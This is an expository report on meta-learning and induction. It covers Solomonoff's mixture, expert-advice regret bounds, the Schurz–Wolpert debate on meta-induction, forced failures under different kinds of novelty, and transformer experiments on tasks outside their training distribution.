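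Large language models may approximate Solomonoff's mixture better than any of these small networks. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that their ability to learn from examples in the prompt could be a sign of this. The review by Genewein and colleagues cites a finding that Chinchilla, a language model trained on text, compressed image data to 48% of its original size and audio to 21%, against 62% and 30% for formats designed for images and audio. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weights explanations by program length. That seems right, since many predictors that weight explanations quite differently would compress ordinary images and speech well.

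### Small errors in rare worlds

Even a very close approximation can lose the guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose average log loss over the training distribution is within ε bits of the ideal. On a task of weight w, the limit rises from log₂(1/w) for the ideal predictor to about 1.58 · (log₂(1/w) + ε/w) for the approximate one, and the ε/w term is large when w is much smaller than ε.

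The second term grows much faster than the first. If ε is 0.001 bits and the task has a weight of one in a million, the limit rises from 20 bits to about 1,600. The extra loss averaged over the training distribution would still be only 0.001 bits, so a test on typical tasks would not reveal the problem. The network that ignored a one-in-a-million coin had this problem.

To show that the second term is unavoidable, Li and Teng take a world whose opening digits are very improbable under the mixture. They alter the ideal predictor only so that it guesses at random for a long time after that opening. This adds almost nothing to the average loss because the opening hardly ever occurs, but the predictor always incurs the extra loss in that world.

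This severely weakens a universal guarantee, because each additional bit in a program halves its weight in Solomonoff's mixture and so doubles the possible loss. With the same gap of 0.001 bits, the limit for a 30-bit program is over a million bits of loss. Changing the universal machine also becomes riskier. For the ideal predictor, a translator of c bits adds an average loss proportional to c, but for an approximation it can multiply the gap by 4^c, or about a million for c = 10.

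These are worst cases, and Li and Teng don't claim that trained networks come near them. They disclose that AI tools helped develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked. Their result also supports a remedy, provided the designer knows which rare family of tasks to protect. If the designer devotes a share λ of the training data to that family, the second term for that family becomes ε/λ, however rare it was before.

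### Prediction with expert advice

The other approach makes no assumption about where the data come from. Over n rounds, a forecaster combines the forecasts of N *experts*, which may be people, simple rules or neural networks. The outcomes may come from a coin, a changing economy or an opponent who wants the forecaster to fail.

The obvious strategy is to copy whichever expert has the best record so far. This can go very badly. Suppose one expert always predicts heads and another always tails. An opponent who makes the current leader wrong in every round causes the copier 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while the better of the two experts makes at most 5,000. A weighted average avoids this:

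1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, forecast the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
3. Observe the outcome, which gives each expert a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between its forecast and the outcome.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−r · loss), where r is a fixed learning rate, and go back to step 2.

An expert that does badly fades gradually instead of being dropped at once. Write L for the forecaster's total loss and L* for that of the best expert. At the end, the best expert's weight is e^(−rL*), and the total weight must be at least as large. The total starts at N, and a standard inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma shows that each round multiplies it by at most e^(−r · loss + r²/8), where the loss is the forecaster's own. (This works for any loss, such as distance, for which an average forecast does no worse than the experts do on average.)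 Therefore

e^(−rL*) ≤ N · e^(−rL + nr²/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/r + nr/8

The right side is smallest when r = √(8 ln N/n), and it then equals √((n/2) ln N). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most 107, or about 0.01 per round. A million experts would raise the total bound only to 263.

No step used a probability for any outcome, so the result holds whatever the outcomes are. The log(1/w) rule does too, although this report first stated it for the true task. For log loss and r = 1, the procedure above is Bayes' rule, so the ideal Bayesian predictor does nearly as well as the best task in its mixture even if none of those tasks generated the data. On the 0.9 coin, for example, the narrow mint's predictor lost only about 8 bits more than a constant forecast of 0.6 would have.

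### Experts that take turns

In a changing world, the best single expert may be a poor standard of comparison, because a different expert may be best after each change. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, 1998) addresses this by having the forecaster take a small share of each expert's weight after each round and distribute it among the others. This keeps every expert's weight large enough to recover quickly. The predictor that always allowed a small chance of a new switching rate did better on restless coins for the same reason.

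The forecaster is now compared with the best *sequence* of experts that switches k times, chosen with hindsight. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the forecaster knows k and the number of rounds n in advance, each switch adds roughly ln N + ln(n/k) + 1 to the ln N under the square root, where N is the number of experts. The added ln N comes from having to find out which expert is now best, and the rest from having to find out when the switch happened. The table gives the resulting limits for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds.

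| Switches | Limit on the extra loss | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 533 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1,991 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 5,270 | 0.53 |

If the outcomes are heads or tails, a forecaster who always answers "one half" loses 0.5 per round. The last limit is no better than that, so it is useless even if the switching sequence of experts never makes a mistake. The guarantee remains true when the best expert changes every ten rounds, but it is only useful if each expert stays best for reasonably long.

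### Meta-learning without a task distribution

In *Online Meta-Learning* (2019), Chelsea Finn and colleagues apply the same idea to whole tasks, which arrive one after another, without assuming that they come from any distribution. The learner keeps a set of starting weights, adjusts them to each task with a little data, and improves them as more tasks arrive. Finn and colleagues compare this learner with the best single set of starting weights in hindsight, adjusted to each task in the same way. This standard is easy to meet if no single set suits all the tasks.

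*Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks* (Denevi, Stamos and Pontil, 2020) compares its learner with a more demanding benchmark, the best solution for each task separately. Each solution is a vector, or list of numbers, that turns inputs into predictions. For a single task of n examples, the limit on the extra loss is roughly proportional to d · √n, where d is the distance from the starting vector to the task's best vector. If the tasks' best vectors lie on average 0.1 from a common centre that is itself 1 away from zero, starting at the centre rather than at zero reduces this limit to about a tenth on average.

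The limit holds for any sequence of tasks, even one chosen by an opponent, but it is small only if the tasks have something in common. A shared centre is a kind of stability across tasks, but the proof doesn't assume it. Without one, the learner loses the benefit of meta-learning but still has a valid guarantee. The guarantee covers only the tasks that the learner has faced. To turn the method into one that provably does well on *new* tasks, Denevi and colleagues return to a statistical setting, in which the data come from a probability distribution.

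### Does this solve the problem of induction?

Schurz thinks that results on prediction with expert advice do much to justify induction. His 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved* defends *meta-induction*, which means weighting the available prediction methods by their past success. In the long run, this does at least as well as the best of those methods in every possible world, including worlds where the future doesn't resemble the past. Ordinary induction has done best so far, so meta-induction currently supports using it. If conditions change and another method starts to do better, meta-induction will shift weight to that one.

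Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to meta-induction as it does to any other learning algorithm. Wolpert doesn't dispute the guarantees for expert advice but regards them as *head-to-head* comparisons. One method can be far ahead of another in some worlds and never far behind in any, yet have the same average error because it is slightly behind in many. That is a real advantage of a kind, but Wolpert argues that it is no reason to prefer the method under standard Bayesian decision theory.

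Wolpert also doubts that the guarantees apply to science as people practise it, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and don't reweight them after every observation. This objection seems fair, though it counts less against using the method in software, which can easily track a thousand experts and reweight them every second.

In his 2023 answer, Schurz points out that Wolpert's equal weights give a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed. Schurz concedes that meta-induction has a small regret in the short run, but he considers this acceptable for a method that does very well in regular worlds and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones.

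Wolpert shows that for any method of choosing between algorithms, there are priors under which it fails and its opposite succeeds. Schurz agrees, but replies that the optimality result for meta-induction covers only *accessible* methods, those whose forecasts the meta-inductivist can see. If the reversed method is accessible and keeps succeeding, meta-induction will learn to follow it.

Wolpert's and Schurz's theorems are compatible, because Wolpert's concerns how well a method can expect to do and Schurz's concerns how far it can fall behind the alternatives. Schurz is right that his guarantee holds in every world, but it gives no reason to expect accurate predictions. For example, a sequence might alternate between heads and tails for 10,000 rounds, a pattern that is easy to notice after six tosses. If the pool contains only "always heads" and "always tails", both experts lose 5,000, and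 the weighted average loses at most 59 more.

Sterkenburg, whose work with Grünwald defends justifications relative to a model, raised a related difficulty for Schurz in 2019. People keep inventing new prediction methods, so Schurz's argument needs a notion of optimality that applies to a growing pool of methods, not just a fixed one. A forecaster can partly solve this by giving each new method a small weight and then doing nearly as well as that method from then on, but this doesn't help with methods that nobody has invented yet.

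### Choosing the pool

A pool that includes every possible method is useful only if some methods start with much more weight than others, as they do in Solomonoff's mixture, and those starting weights are an inductive bias. For n rounds of heads or tails, there are 2^n possible sequences of forecasts, one of which is bound to be perfect. But with N = 2^n equally weighted experts, the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to 0.59 per round, which is more than you would lose by always answering "one half".

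These methods therefore require, instead of stability, that something in the pool does well and has enough starting weight and enough rounds for its performance to affect the result. But every method in the pool may be poor. If all of Google's forecasting models in 2009 had been fitted to winter flu, the best combination of them would still have missed the spring outbreak.

This is much less than the stable-world principle requires, so a forecaster with both a complex model and a simple rule doesn't have to decide in advance whether the world is stable enough for the complex model. Over 260 weekly forecasts, the weighted average of the two loses at most 9.5 more than the better one, or 0.04 per week on a scale from 0 to 1. The same method protects a meta-learned adapter. A predictor that gives half its weight to the narrow mint and half to the broad one loses at most 1 bit more than the better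 of the two, so its expected excess loss on the 0.9 coin is at most 5.7 bits instead of 334.

The protection depends on repeated feedback. For a single forecast with two experts, the limit is 0.59, and a forecaster who answers "one half" can guarantee 0.5. When people face a decision only once, such as how to respond to the first weeks of a new virus, the weights cannot be updated before the decision is made.

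## Kinds of novelty and which failures are forced

A failure is *forced* on a group of learners if none of them can avoid it. Some kinds of novelty force a failure on every possible learner. Others force one only on predictors that a computer can run, or only on the ideal Bayesian predictor for a narrow task distribution, and some force none. The usual label "out-of-distribution" covers nearly all of these cases, so by itself it gives little idea of whether better meta-training would help.

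### New tasks inside the support

Laplace's rule learns a coin of bias 0.3141 from the broad mint like any other, even if that exact bias never came up in training. Genewein and colleagues show that, for this mint, the predictor's posterior variance for the bias is at most 1/(4n) after n tosses, whatever their outcomes, so the standard deviation is at most 0.05 after 100 tosses.

A network can still get this wrong if it trained on too few coins. If meta-training keeps reusing the same ten coins, the predictor with the lowest training loss is the ideal one for those ten rather than for the mint they came from. If their biases are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, that predictor eventually treats a 0.31 coin as a 0.35 coin. This adds only about 5 bits of loss per 1,000 tosses, but the gaps between training tasks are much wider when a task has many parameters instead of one. Azizian and Hasan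 (2025) distinguish the same two predictors in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*. Their bound generally requires far more training tasks than examples per task, and they cite earlier regression experiments that needed thousands of tasks for prompts of 16 or 64 examples.

The ideal predictor takes longer to learn a task that is very rare in the task distribution, but it does learn it, because a weight of w adds at most log(1/w) to the total loss. Azizian and Hasan prove a related result about the predictor's state after the last example, which is usually all that matters to someone writing a prompt. They bound how far the tasks that still have substantial weight can be from the true one. After T examples, the part of the bound that depends on w is proportional to log(1/w)/T.

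The delay therefore depends on how quickly tasks become rarer away from the center of the task distribution. Suppose each task is a single number and the training tasks follow a bell curve around zero. The delay for a remote task then grows with the square of its distance from zero, so a task at 100 needs about 100 times as many examples as one at 10. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which produces remote tasks more often, the delay can grow with only the logarithm of the distance, so a task at 100 needs about twice as many examples as one at 10. But a network needs more training tasks to learn a heavy-tailed distribution well.

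Sometimes the task is familiar and only the instruction is new. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave the language model Qwen3 up to 50 worked examples of three-digit addition with the wrong symbol between the numbers. When every example used a multiplication sign, the first examples changed the model's confidence in the right answer a great deal, and later ones changed it less and less. When the wrong symbol varied between examples, the changes stayed large and irregular.

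They explain this by treating one misleading instruction as a fixed amount of evidence against the right task, which enough examples can outweigh. If every example brings a new misleading instruction, the evidence against the right task grows with the number of examples. The predictor then settles on the right task only if the evidence for it grows faster, which isn't guaranteed. If training had never paired an instruction with the task, Bayes' rule alone would give no answer, so to prove their theorem for that case they have to assume how the predictor extends to such instructions. Tong and colleagues accept that nobody outside the developer can check whether Qwen3's training data included these pairings.

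### Tasks that no covered task imitates

Suppose a sequence alternates between heads and tails. The broad mint makes coins of every bias, but none of them alternates, so the prediction from Laplace's rule stays near 1/2. Over 1,000 tosses the rule loses about 1,005 bits, whereas someone who knows the pattern loses nothing. More tosses don't help, because the order of the tosses is irrelevant under every hypothesis the rule allows.

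Statisticians call this *misspecification*. For independent observations, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the predictor's weight gathers near the supported tasks with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the conditions for a finite list of tasks: every divergence is finite, one task is closer than all the others, and every task starts with positive weight. For more general sets of tasks, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by examples that the usual condition on the support is not enough to guarantee this result.

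If two known tasks are equally close to a new one, the predictor may never settle on either. Suppose a mint makes only coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, and the ideal predictor for those coins is given a fair coin. Before any toss, it gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is exactly right. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After a few dozen tosses, nearly all the weight is usually on one of the two wrong coins, and it occasionally shifts to the other. Over 1,000 tosses, the predictor loses about 298 bits more than if it had never learned from the tosses.

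A task outside the support does not always cause this kind of failure. Suppose a machine picks a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin at random and tosses it 1,000 times. This process has no single bias, so it is not on a list of coins. But in each run it behaves exactly like a coin on the list, and Laplace's rule learns it easily. The ideal predictor fails permanently only if no covered task eventually predicts the new data about as well as the true task does.

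A trained network may also behave differently from the ideal predictor. If the data have zero probability under every covered task, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, borrows the phrase "go into a coma" for predictors that reach this point. For example, if a mint makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, none of its coins ever lands heads and then tails, so the training sequences don't constrain what a network predicts after seeing that result. The network might still predict well, by luck or because of its architecture.

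### What a prompt can and cannot do

Whether a predictor can learn a task from the task's own data is a separate question from whether the right prompt can make it ideal for a chosen target. To find such a prompt, an engineer who already has samples from the target looks for a *prefix*, a short input before the data that puts the predictor into the best starting state.

Genewein and colleagues show that a suitable prefix exists for an ideal Bayesian predictor if the target is a single task within the support. For instance, a prefix of 998 tosses with 199 heads prepares Laplace's rule for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. The rule then predicts exactly 0.2, and another 50 tosses hardly change that.

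Genewein and colleagues also describe two limits. The first applies to targets that are mixtures, such as a supply of coins, half with a bias of 0.2 and half with a bias of 0.8. If all biases start out equally likely, the predictor's distribution over biases has a single peak after any run of tosses, so no prefix can give it the two peaks that this target requires. They prove this for a family of priors that includes the uniform one. Some other priors are exceptions, such as one that already has a gap in the middle. The second limit applies to a task that lies outside the support and requires behaviour unlike that of any covered task. They argue for this limit but do not prove it in general, and they concede that it may be hard to say which tasks are substantially novel for today's largest models.

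A sequence of five heads and five tails shows the first limit. After it, the ideal predictor for the two-coin supply again gives heads a probability of 1/2, and one more head raises that to 0.68. Under Laplace's rule, the same head raises the probability from 1/2 to only 0.54, and the increase would be even smaller after a longer balanced sequence.

To test the theory, Genewein and colleagues trained a small transformer and a recurrent network on the broad mint and then adapted them to new targets. Four methods tuned a six-position prefix, and five tuned some or all of the weights. When the target was a single coin of bias 0.2, one prefix method, *soft prompting*, made both networks optimal. It feeds the network lists of numbers that no real toss would produce, instead of heads and tails. The best of the 64 possible six-toss prefixes was not optimal.

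When the target was the two-coin supply, no prefix method reached the optimum, not even soft prompting with 25 positions. Tuning all the weights did, and so did LoRA, which uses fewer resources by training only a small correction added to the transformer's weights. Soft prompting had as many training sequences from the new supply as these methods (256,000), so it probably fell short because it could change only the input.

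The networks may still have been able to learn the coins in the two-coin supply, because the broad mint covers each coin's bias. Over 200 tosses of such a coin, Laplace's rule has an expected excess loss of about 3.1 bits, compared with about 1 bit for the ideal two-coin predictor. No prompt can close that gap of roughly 2 bits, but Laplace's rule still learns each coin. The coin experiments tested only the first limit, because they included no target task outside the support.

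### New tasks made of familiar steps

Suppose an adapter has trained on only two tasks, adding 1 to a number and doubling it, and then receives the examples 3 → 7 and 5 → 11. Neither task fits these examples, and the ideal predictor cannot infer "double, then add 1" because its task distribution does not include that rule. If the examples include the intermediate results, as in 3 → 6 → 7 and 5 → 10 → 11, each step is a task the adapter has learned.

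Tong and colleagues analyse this situation. Suppose someone supplies a plan that divides an unsupported task into K supported steps, along with N worked examples that include the intermediate results. Their theorem then bounds the error of the final answer by a sum over the steps:

Σ_k [β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k]

Here α_k is the rate at which examples distinguish step k from other supported tasks, β_k covers difficulties that do not depend on the number of examples, and ε_k allows for the real model's departure from the ideal predictor. If each of ten steps goes wrong at most 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 10% of the time. More examples reduce the first term for each step, but the final answer can still be wrong if the model carries out one step badly.

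The bound assumes each step gets its own prompt and passes on only its result. If the model writes all the steps in one continuous text, the bound needs another term for the influence of everything else in that text.

Tong and colleagues tested how much supported steps matter with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model that could already add numbers of up to five digits. They trained it on 20,000 six-digit sums and used seven-digit addition as the new task. One plan separated the last digit of each number from the first six, added the parts, and combined the results. The model had practised each of these operations on 10,000 examples. The other plan was also mathematically correct but included steps the model had not practised, such as adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000.

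The practised plan was substantially more accurate than asking for the sum directly, and most of its errors came in the final step of combining the results. The unpractised plan became less accurate with each step and often did worse than no plan. This is good evidence that a plan's success depends on how reliably the model can carry out its steps, but weaker evidence about tasks strictly outside the support, because Llama's original training text very probably contained some seven-digit sums.

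Tong and colleagues also wrote both plans themselves. They study how well a model carries out a given plan and leave open how it would find one. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by including the combinations in the task distribution from the start. With two basic operations and up to ten steps, there are only 2,046 possible plans, so weighting them equally would add at most 11 bits to the ideal predictor's loss. With 100 operations, the limit is about 66 bits, which is still small for a long task, but nobody could train on more than a tiny fraction of the plans.

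### A break with no warning

Examples may fail to identify the right task even when the support includes it. Tong and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the United States. Both pairs fit the rules "capital" and "largest city", but the answer is Washington under the first rule and New York under the second. In a similar test in which Qwen3 had to name a sport for each country, accuracy was about 60% with eight examples that clearly pointed to one rule, compared with 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

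A sudden break creates the same difficulty over time. Suppose that in one world a coin lands heads on every toss, and in another it lands heads 1,000 times and then always tails. After 1,000 tosses, a learner has the same data in both worlds, so it must make the same forecast. If it gives heads probability p, its loss on the next toss is −log₂ p in the first world and −log₂(1 − p) in the second. At least one of these losses is 1 bit or more, and making one smaller makes the other larger.

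Meta-training doesn't remove this difficulty, because the training tasks are part of the past that both worlds share. Unlimited computing power doesn't remove it either, so the argument also applies to Solomonoff's mixture.

A learner that bets on the break will do badly if none comes. Meta-training can at least help a learner choose a sensible p. If breaks came once in 1,000 tosses during training and still do, the best forecast gives "no break" a probability of 0.999. This forecast loses about 10 bits when a break occurs and 0.0014 bits otherwise, an average of about 0.011 bits per toss. No learner can improve on that average if nothing else in the data indicates when a break is coming.

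A partial warning helps only to the extent that it distinguishes a world where a break is coming from one where it isn't. Suppose a sign precedes 30% of breaks and never appears without one. For any learner that must say whether a break is coming, the probabilities of error in the two worlds must add up to at least 0.7.

Under this argument, a loss is unavoidable only at the moment of the break, because the two worlds produce different data from then on. An undetectable break could therefore explain why Google Flu Trends was wrong in the first weeks of swine flu, but not why its estimates stayed too low for months while reports of the outbreak kept coming in.

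### A sequence built to contradict the predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that a universal method of prediction eventually detect every pattern a computer can generate, and that a computer be able to carry out the method.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both conditions. It uses a sequence in which each digit is whichever one the method gives the lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence by running the method, so the method should detect the pattern, yet it never gives the actual digit a probability above 1/2. This is a *diagonal argument*, the kind of reasoning Kurt Gödel used in his incompleteness theorems.

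If ties always go to heads, applying this construction to Laplace's rule produces strict alternation, the sequence on which the rule lost 1,005 bits. The first prediction is a tie, so the first toss is heads. The rule then gives heads the higher probability, so the second toss is tails, which restores the tie. A sequence that defeats a predictor can therefore be simple, and another predictor could learn this one within a few tosses. But if that predictor runs on a computer, another sequence defeats it.

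Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, adds that making the predictor guess at random doesn't help. A program can estimate the guessing probabilities and generate a sequence on which the predictor does essentially no better than chance. The program that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor's own program, so a predictor that can learn *every* sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself take roughly n bits or more to describe.

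A short program can still learn some extremely complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0, for example, eventually makes only correct predictions on any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. A neural network with billions of weights is long enough that Legg's theorem does not rule out its learning every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but the theorem does not show that training would produce such a network.

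Solomonoff's mixture does learn all these sequences, but only because no computer can run it exactly. Sterkenburg considers a compromise, predictors whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below with increasingly high estimates. None of these predictors can learn every computable sequence either, as another sequence shows. It consists of 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passes 1/2, then has a single 0, and then repeats the process. Every 0 comes when the predictor favors a 1, so its predictions never settle. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's two conditions cannot be reconciled and that no universal prediction method exists.

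A virus has no copy of the predictor to work from, but a competitor in a financial market might have one.

### More evidence than the learner can hold

Once its weights are frozen, an adapter can use only what is still in its context or memory. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises a result by Wakayama and Suzuki that separates two sources of squared error. One is the *Bayes gap*, which depends on the model and can shrink with better training. The other is the *posterior variance*, which depends only on the task distribution and context length.

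When an adapter estimates the bias of a coin from the broad mint, the posterior variance after n tosses averages 1/(6(n + 2)). With room for ten tosses, the typical error of its estimate is therefore at least 0.12, however large the network is. With room for 1,000 tosses, this limit falls to 0.013.

A short context can turn a delay into permanent failure. Suppose the narrow mint's coins normally have biases from 0.4 to 0.6, but one coin in a million has a bias of 0.9, and the adapter retains only the last 20 tosses. The adapter needs about 20 bits of evidence to favour the 0.9 coin over all the others combined. Twenty heads in a row provide only about 14.5 bits, so even the best predictor with this context never identifies the coin, however many tosses there are.

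The amount of data matters less if the learner can summarise it. A recurrent network that keeps two running counts can learn from a billion coin tosses, because the counts contain everything relevant about the coin. Other tasks cannot be compressed. If a task assigns a random yes or no to each of 1,000 names and the learner has 500 bits to store the answers, information theory implies that it will get at least 11% of the names wrong on average, however it uses those bits.

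The table sorts the kinds of novelty by which learners must fail.

| Kind of novelty | Who must fail | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| A break with no warning | Every learner, in at least one of the two possible worlds | Quick adaptation after the break |
| Evidence that exceeds the context or memory | Every learner with the same limit | A longer context or more memory |
| A sequence built to contradict the predictor | Any computable predictor, each on its own sequence | Keeping the predictor secret |
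| A task that no covered task imitates | The ideal predictor for a limited task distribution | A broader task distribution, or further training of the weights |
| An unsupported task made of supported steps | The same ideal predictor, if it has no plan | A plan whose steps are all supported |
| A covered but improbable task | Nobody, given enough examples | More examples, or more weight on such tasks in training |
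| An unseen member of a covered family | Nobody | Enough different training tasks |

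## Experiments on networks given tasks outside their training

The ideal Bayesian predictor for a limited task distribution must fail on a task unlike any in that distribution. But a trained network only approximates that predictor, and its departures from the ideal may help it on such tasks. Researchers have tested this mostly with small transformers that learn mathematical functions from examples, because in that setting they know exactly which tasks the training included.

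### From a list of tasks to a whole family

The simplest of these functions are *linear*. The input is a list of numbers, and the output is their weighted sum, sometimes with random noise added. Each set of weights is one task. The network receives some inputs with their outputs and then predicts the output for a new input, so it has to estimate the weights, much as the coin networks estimate a coin's bias.

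Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total number of sequences fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the ideal predictor for exactly those tasks, and it could not solve new ones. With enough tasks, it could solve new ones, and its predictions no longer matched those of the ideal predictor for the training tasks. For a smaller version of the network, this change came at about 2,900 tasks. Beyond that number, training went much as if every sequence had come from a new task.

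Raventós and colleagues conclude that a network must depart from the ideal predictor to learn new tasks. That is true of the ideal predictor for the training tasks. But the new tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, so the network may have come closer to the ideal predictor for the source. A harder test would use tasks that the source could never have produced.

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) describes an early test that left whole classes of function out of training. According to *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the network identified the right class when the examples came from one in the training mixture. It performed poorly on the missing classes, even when their functions were only combinations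 or extreme versions of those it had trained on.

### Linear functions from part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, kept to linear functions of ten inputs but required the squares of each function's ten weights to add up to 1. Each task is therefore a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two points measures how different the tasks are. At 180°, every weight has the opposite sign.

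Goddard and colleagues picked one point on the sphere as the centre and trained only on tasks within a certain angle of it, the *half-angle* of the resulting cap. They trained twelve ten-layer transformers, one for each half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each network saw about 7.4 million sequences of 50 examples, with a new task from its cap for each sequence. They then tested the networks on tasks from all over the sphere, in bands 5° wide.

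Networks trained on a cap with a half-angle below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap but worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, this change came at about 135°. A second run with different random starting weights and tasks gave consistent results.

The table compares the noise-free networks with the ideal predictor for each cap. On an uncovered task, the best this predictor can do is choose the closest covered task. The error is the average squared difference from the true output, so always answering zero gives an error of 1.

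| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere covered | Ideal predictor's error on a task 175° from the centre | Trained network outside the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.29 | Some success, with large errors |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 | Some success, with large errors |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 | Around the change |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.47 | About as good as inside |

"Part of the sphere" here means nearly all of it, which makes the result less surprising than it first sounds. But the share covered can't fully explain the result, because the change also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The angle was about the same with two, three or ten layers. The missing tasks are also more than minor variations on the covered ones, since a task 175° from the centre is 55° away from the nearest task in a 120° cap.

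Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks each, and found that the effect of the number of tasks depended on the width of the cap. With few tasks, a network tended to learn only those tasks. With many tasks from a narrow cap, it learned new tasks inside the cap. It learned tasks from across the whole sphere only if the training tasks were numerous and spread widely enough. Adding training tasks can therefore fail to help if they are all similar to the existing ones.

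### How a network can beat the ideal predictor

The ideal predictor has the lowest average error over tasks in the cap, but its derivation doesn't cover tasks outside the cap. A network can therefore beat it on those tasks without contradicting any theorem. Why training would produce such a network still needs an explanation.

Without noise, ten examples are enough to determine ten weights. From then on, *least squares*, the standard method of choosing the weights that best fit the examples, is exactly right for every linear function, without any information about the cap. The ideal predictor is also exactly right by then, but only for tasks in the cap. The two methods therefore do equally well in training on the last 40 of the 50 predictions in a sequence. Knowing the cap helps with the first ten predictions, but it helps less the wider the cap is. A network that learns least squares does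 only slightly worse in training, and it also works for tasks from the rest of the sphere. Above the change, the networks' errors were close to those of least squares, although they never fell to exactly zero.

Without noise, the ideal predictor can soon make no prediction on a task that training didn't cover, so the comparison with the closest covered task favors the ideal predictor.

Noise closes this loophole by giving the ideal predictor a definite answer on every sequence, since any covered task could then have produced any data with some tiny probability. Networks trained on wide enough caps still departed from that answer, and they could do so with almost no increase in training loss. For a 135° cap and a task 175° from its centre, fifty noisy examples favour the true task over the closest covered one by about 68 bits on average. The covered task would produce data favouring the uncovered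 one that strongly less than once in 10²⁰ sequences, so training on a few million sequences will almost never test whether a network gives the ideal answer on such data.

So the network's behaviour outside the cap depends on something other than its task distribution. That leaves the architecture and the training method, which lead the network to fit the training sequences in some ways rather than others. Goddard and colleagues saw a sign of such a preference in narrow caps. Early in training, the network used only the part of each input that lay along the direction of the cap's centre, and it learned to use the other directions later. The task distribution was the same throughout, so this order must have come from how the network was built and trained.

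This changes what step 2 of the relocation argument can establish. The predictor with the lowest average loss is still the ideal Bayesian one, but a network with almost the lowest loss won't necessarily fail wherever the ideal predictor does. Some of the adapter's assumptions come from its architecture and training, and these can let it handle tasks well outside the support of the task distribution.

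A network that succeeds on tasks outside its training still relies on assumptions about those tasks. Least squares worked on the rest of the sphere because the tasks there were linear too. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior over tasks would give the performance they observed, so even in this simple case nobody has written down what the network assumes, whereas a designer can at least inspect a list of training tasks.

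### Networks given a new kind of function

Wang and colleagues trained three transformers from scratch, each on a different class of functions of 20 inputs. One learned linear functions, another quadratic functions (which square each input before weighting it), and the third small neural networks built from *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero. To see how the transformers handled a new type of task, they then gave each one examples from the classes it had not trained on.

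With enough examples, a transformer did about as well on an unfamiliar class of functions as an ordinary model of its *training* class fitted to the same examples. For example, the transformer trained on linear functions handled quadratic data much like linear regression. Its error also peaked sharply when the number of examples equaled the number of input variables, as it does in linear regression. At that point, the fitted function passes through every example, even if that requires extreme weights.

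Wang and colleagues then trained a transformer on all three classes and tested it on four new kinds of function, including cubic functions and square roots. It did about as well on each as the best of the three specialists, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. Training on more classes had given it more kinds of function to choose from, but there was no sign that it could learn any others. More variety within a single training class didn't help with new classes either.

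They prove, for a simplified case, that such a choice follows from Bayes' rule. The training tasks form several groups of linear functions. The ideal predictor gives more weight to a group whose typical function fits the examples better and whose inputs resemble those in the prompt, even when the true function lies outside every group. The same mechanism leads the narrow mint's predictor to settle on a bias of 0.6 for a coin whose true bias is 0.9.

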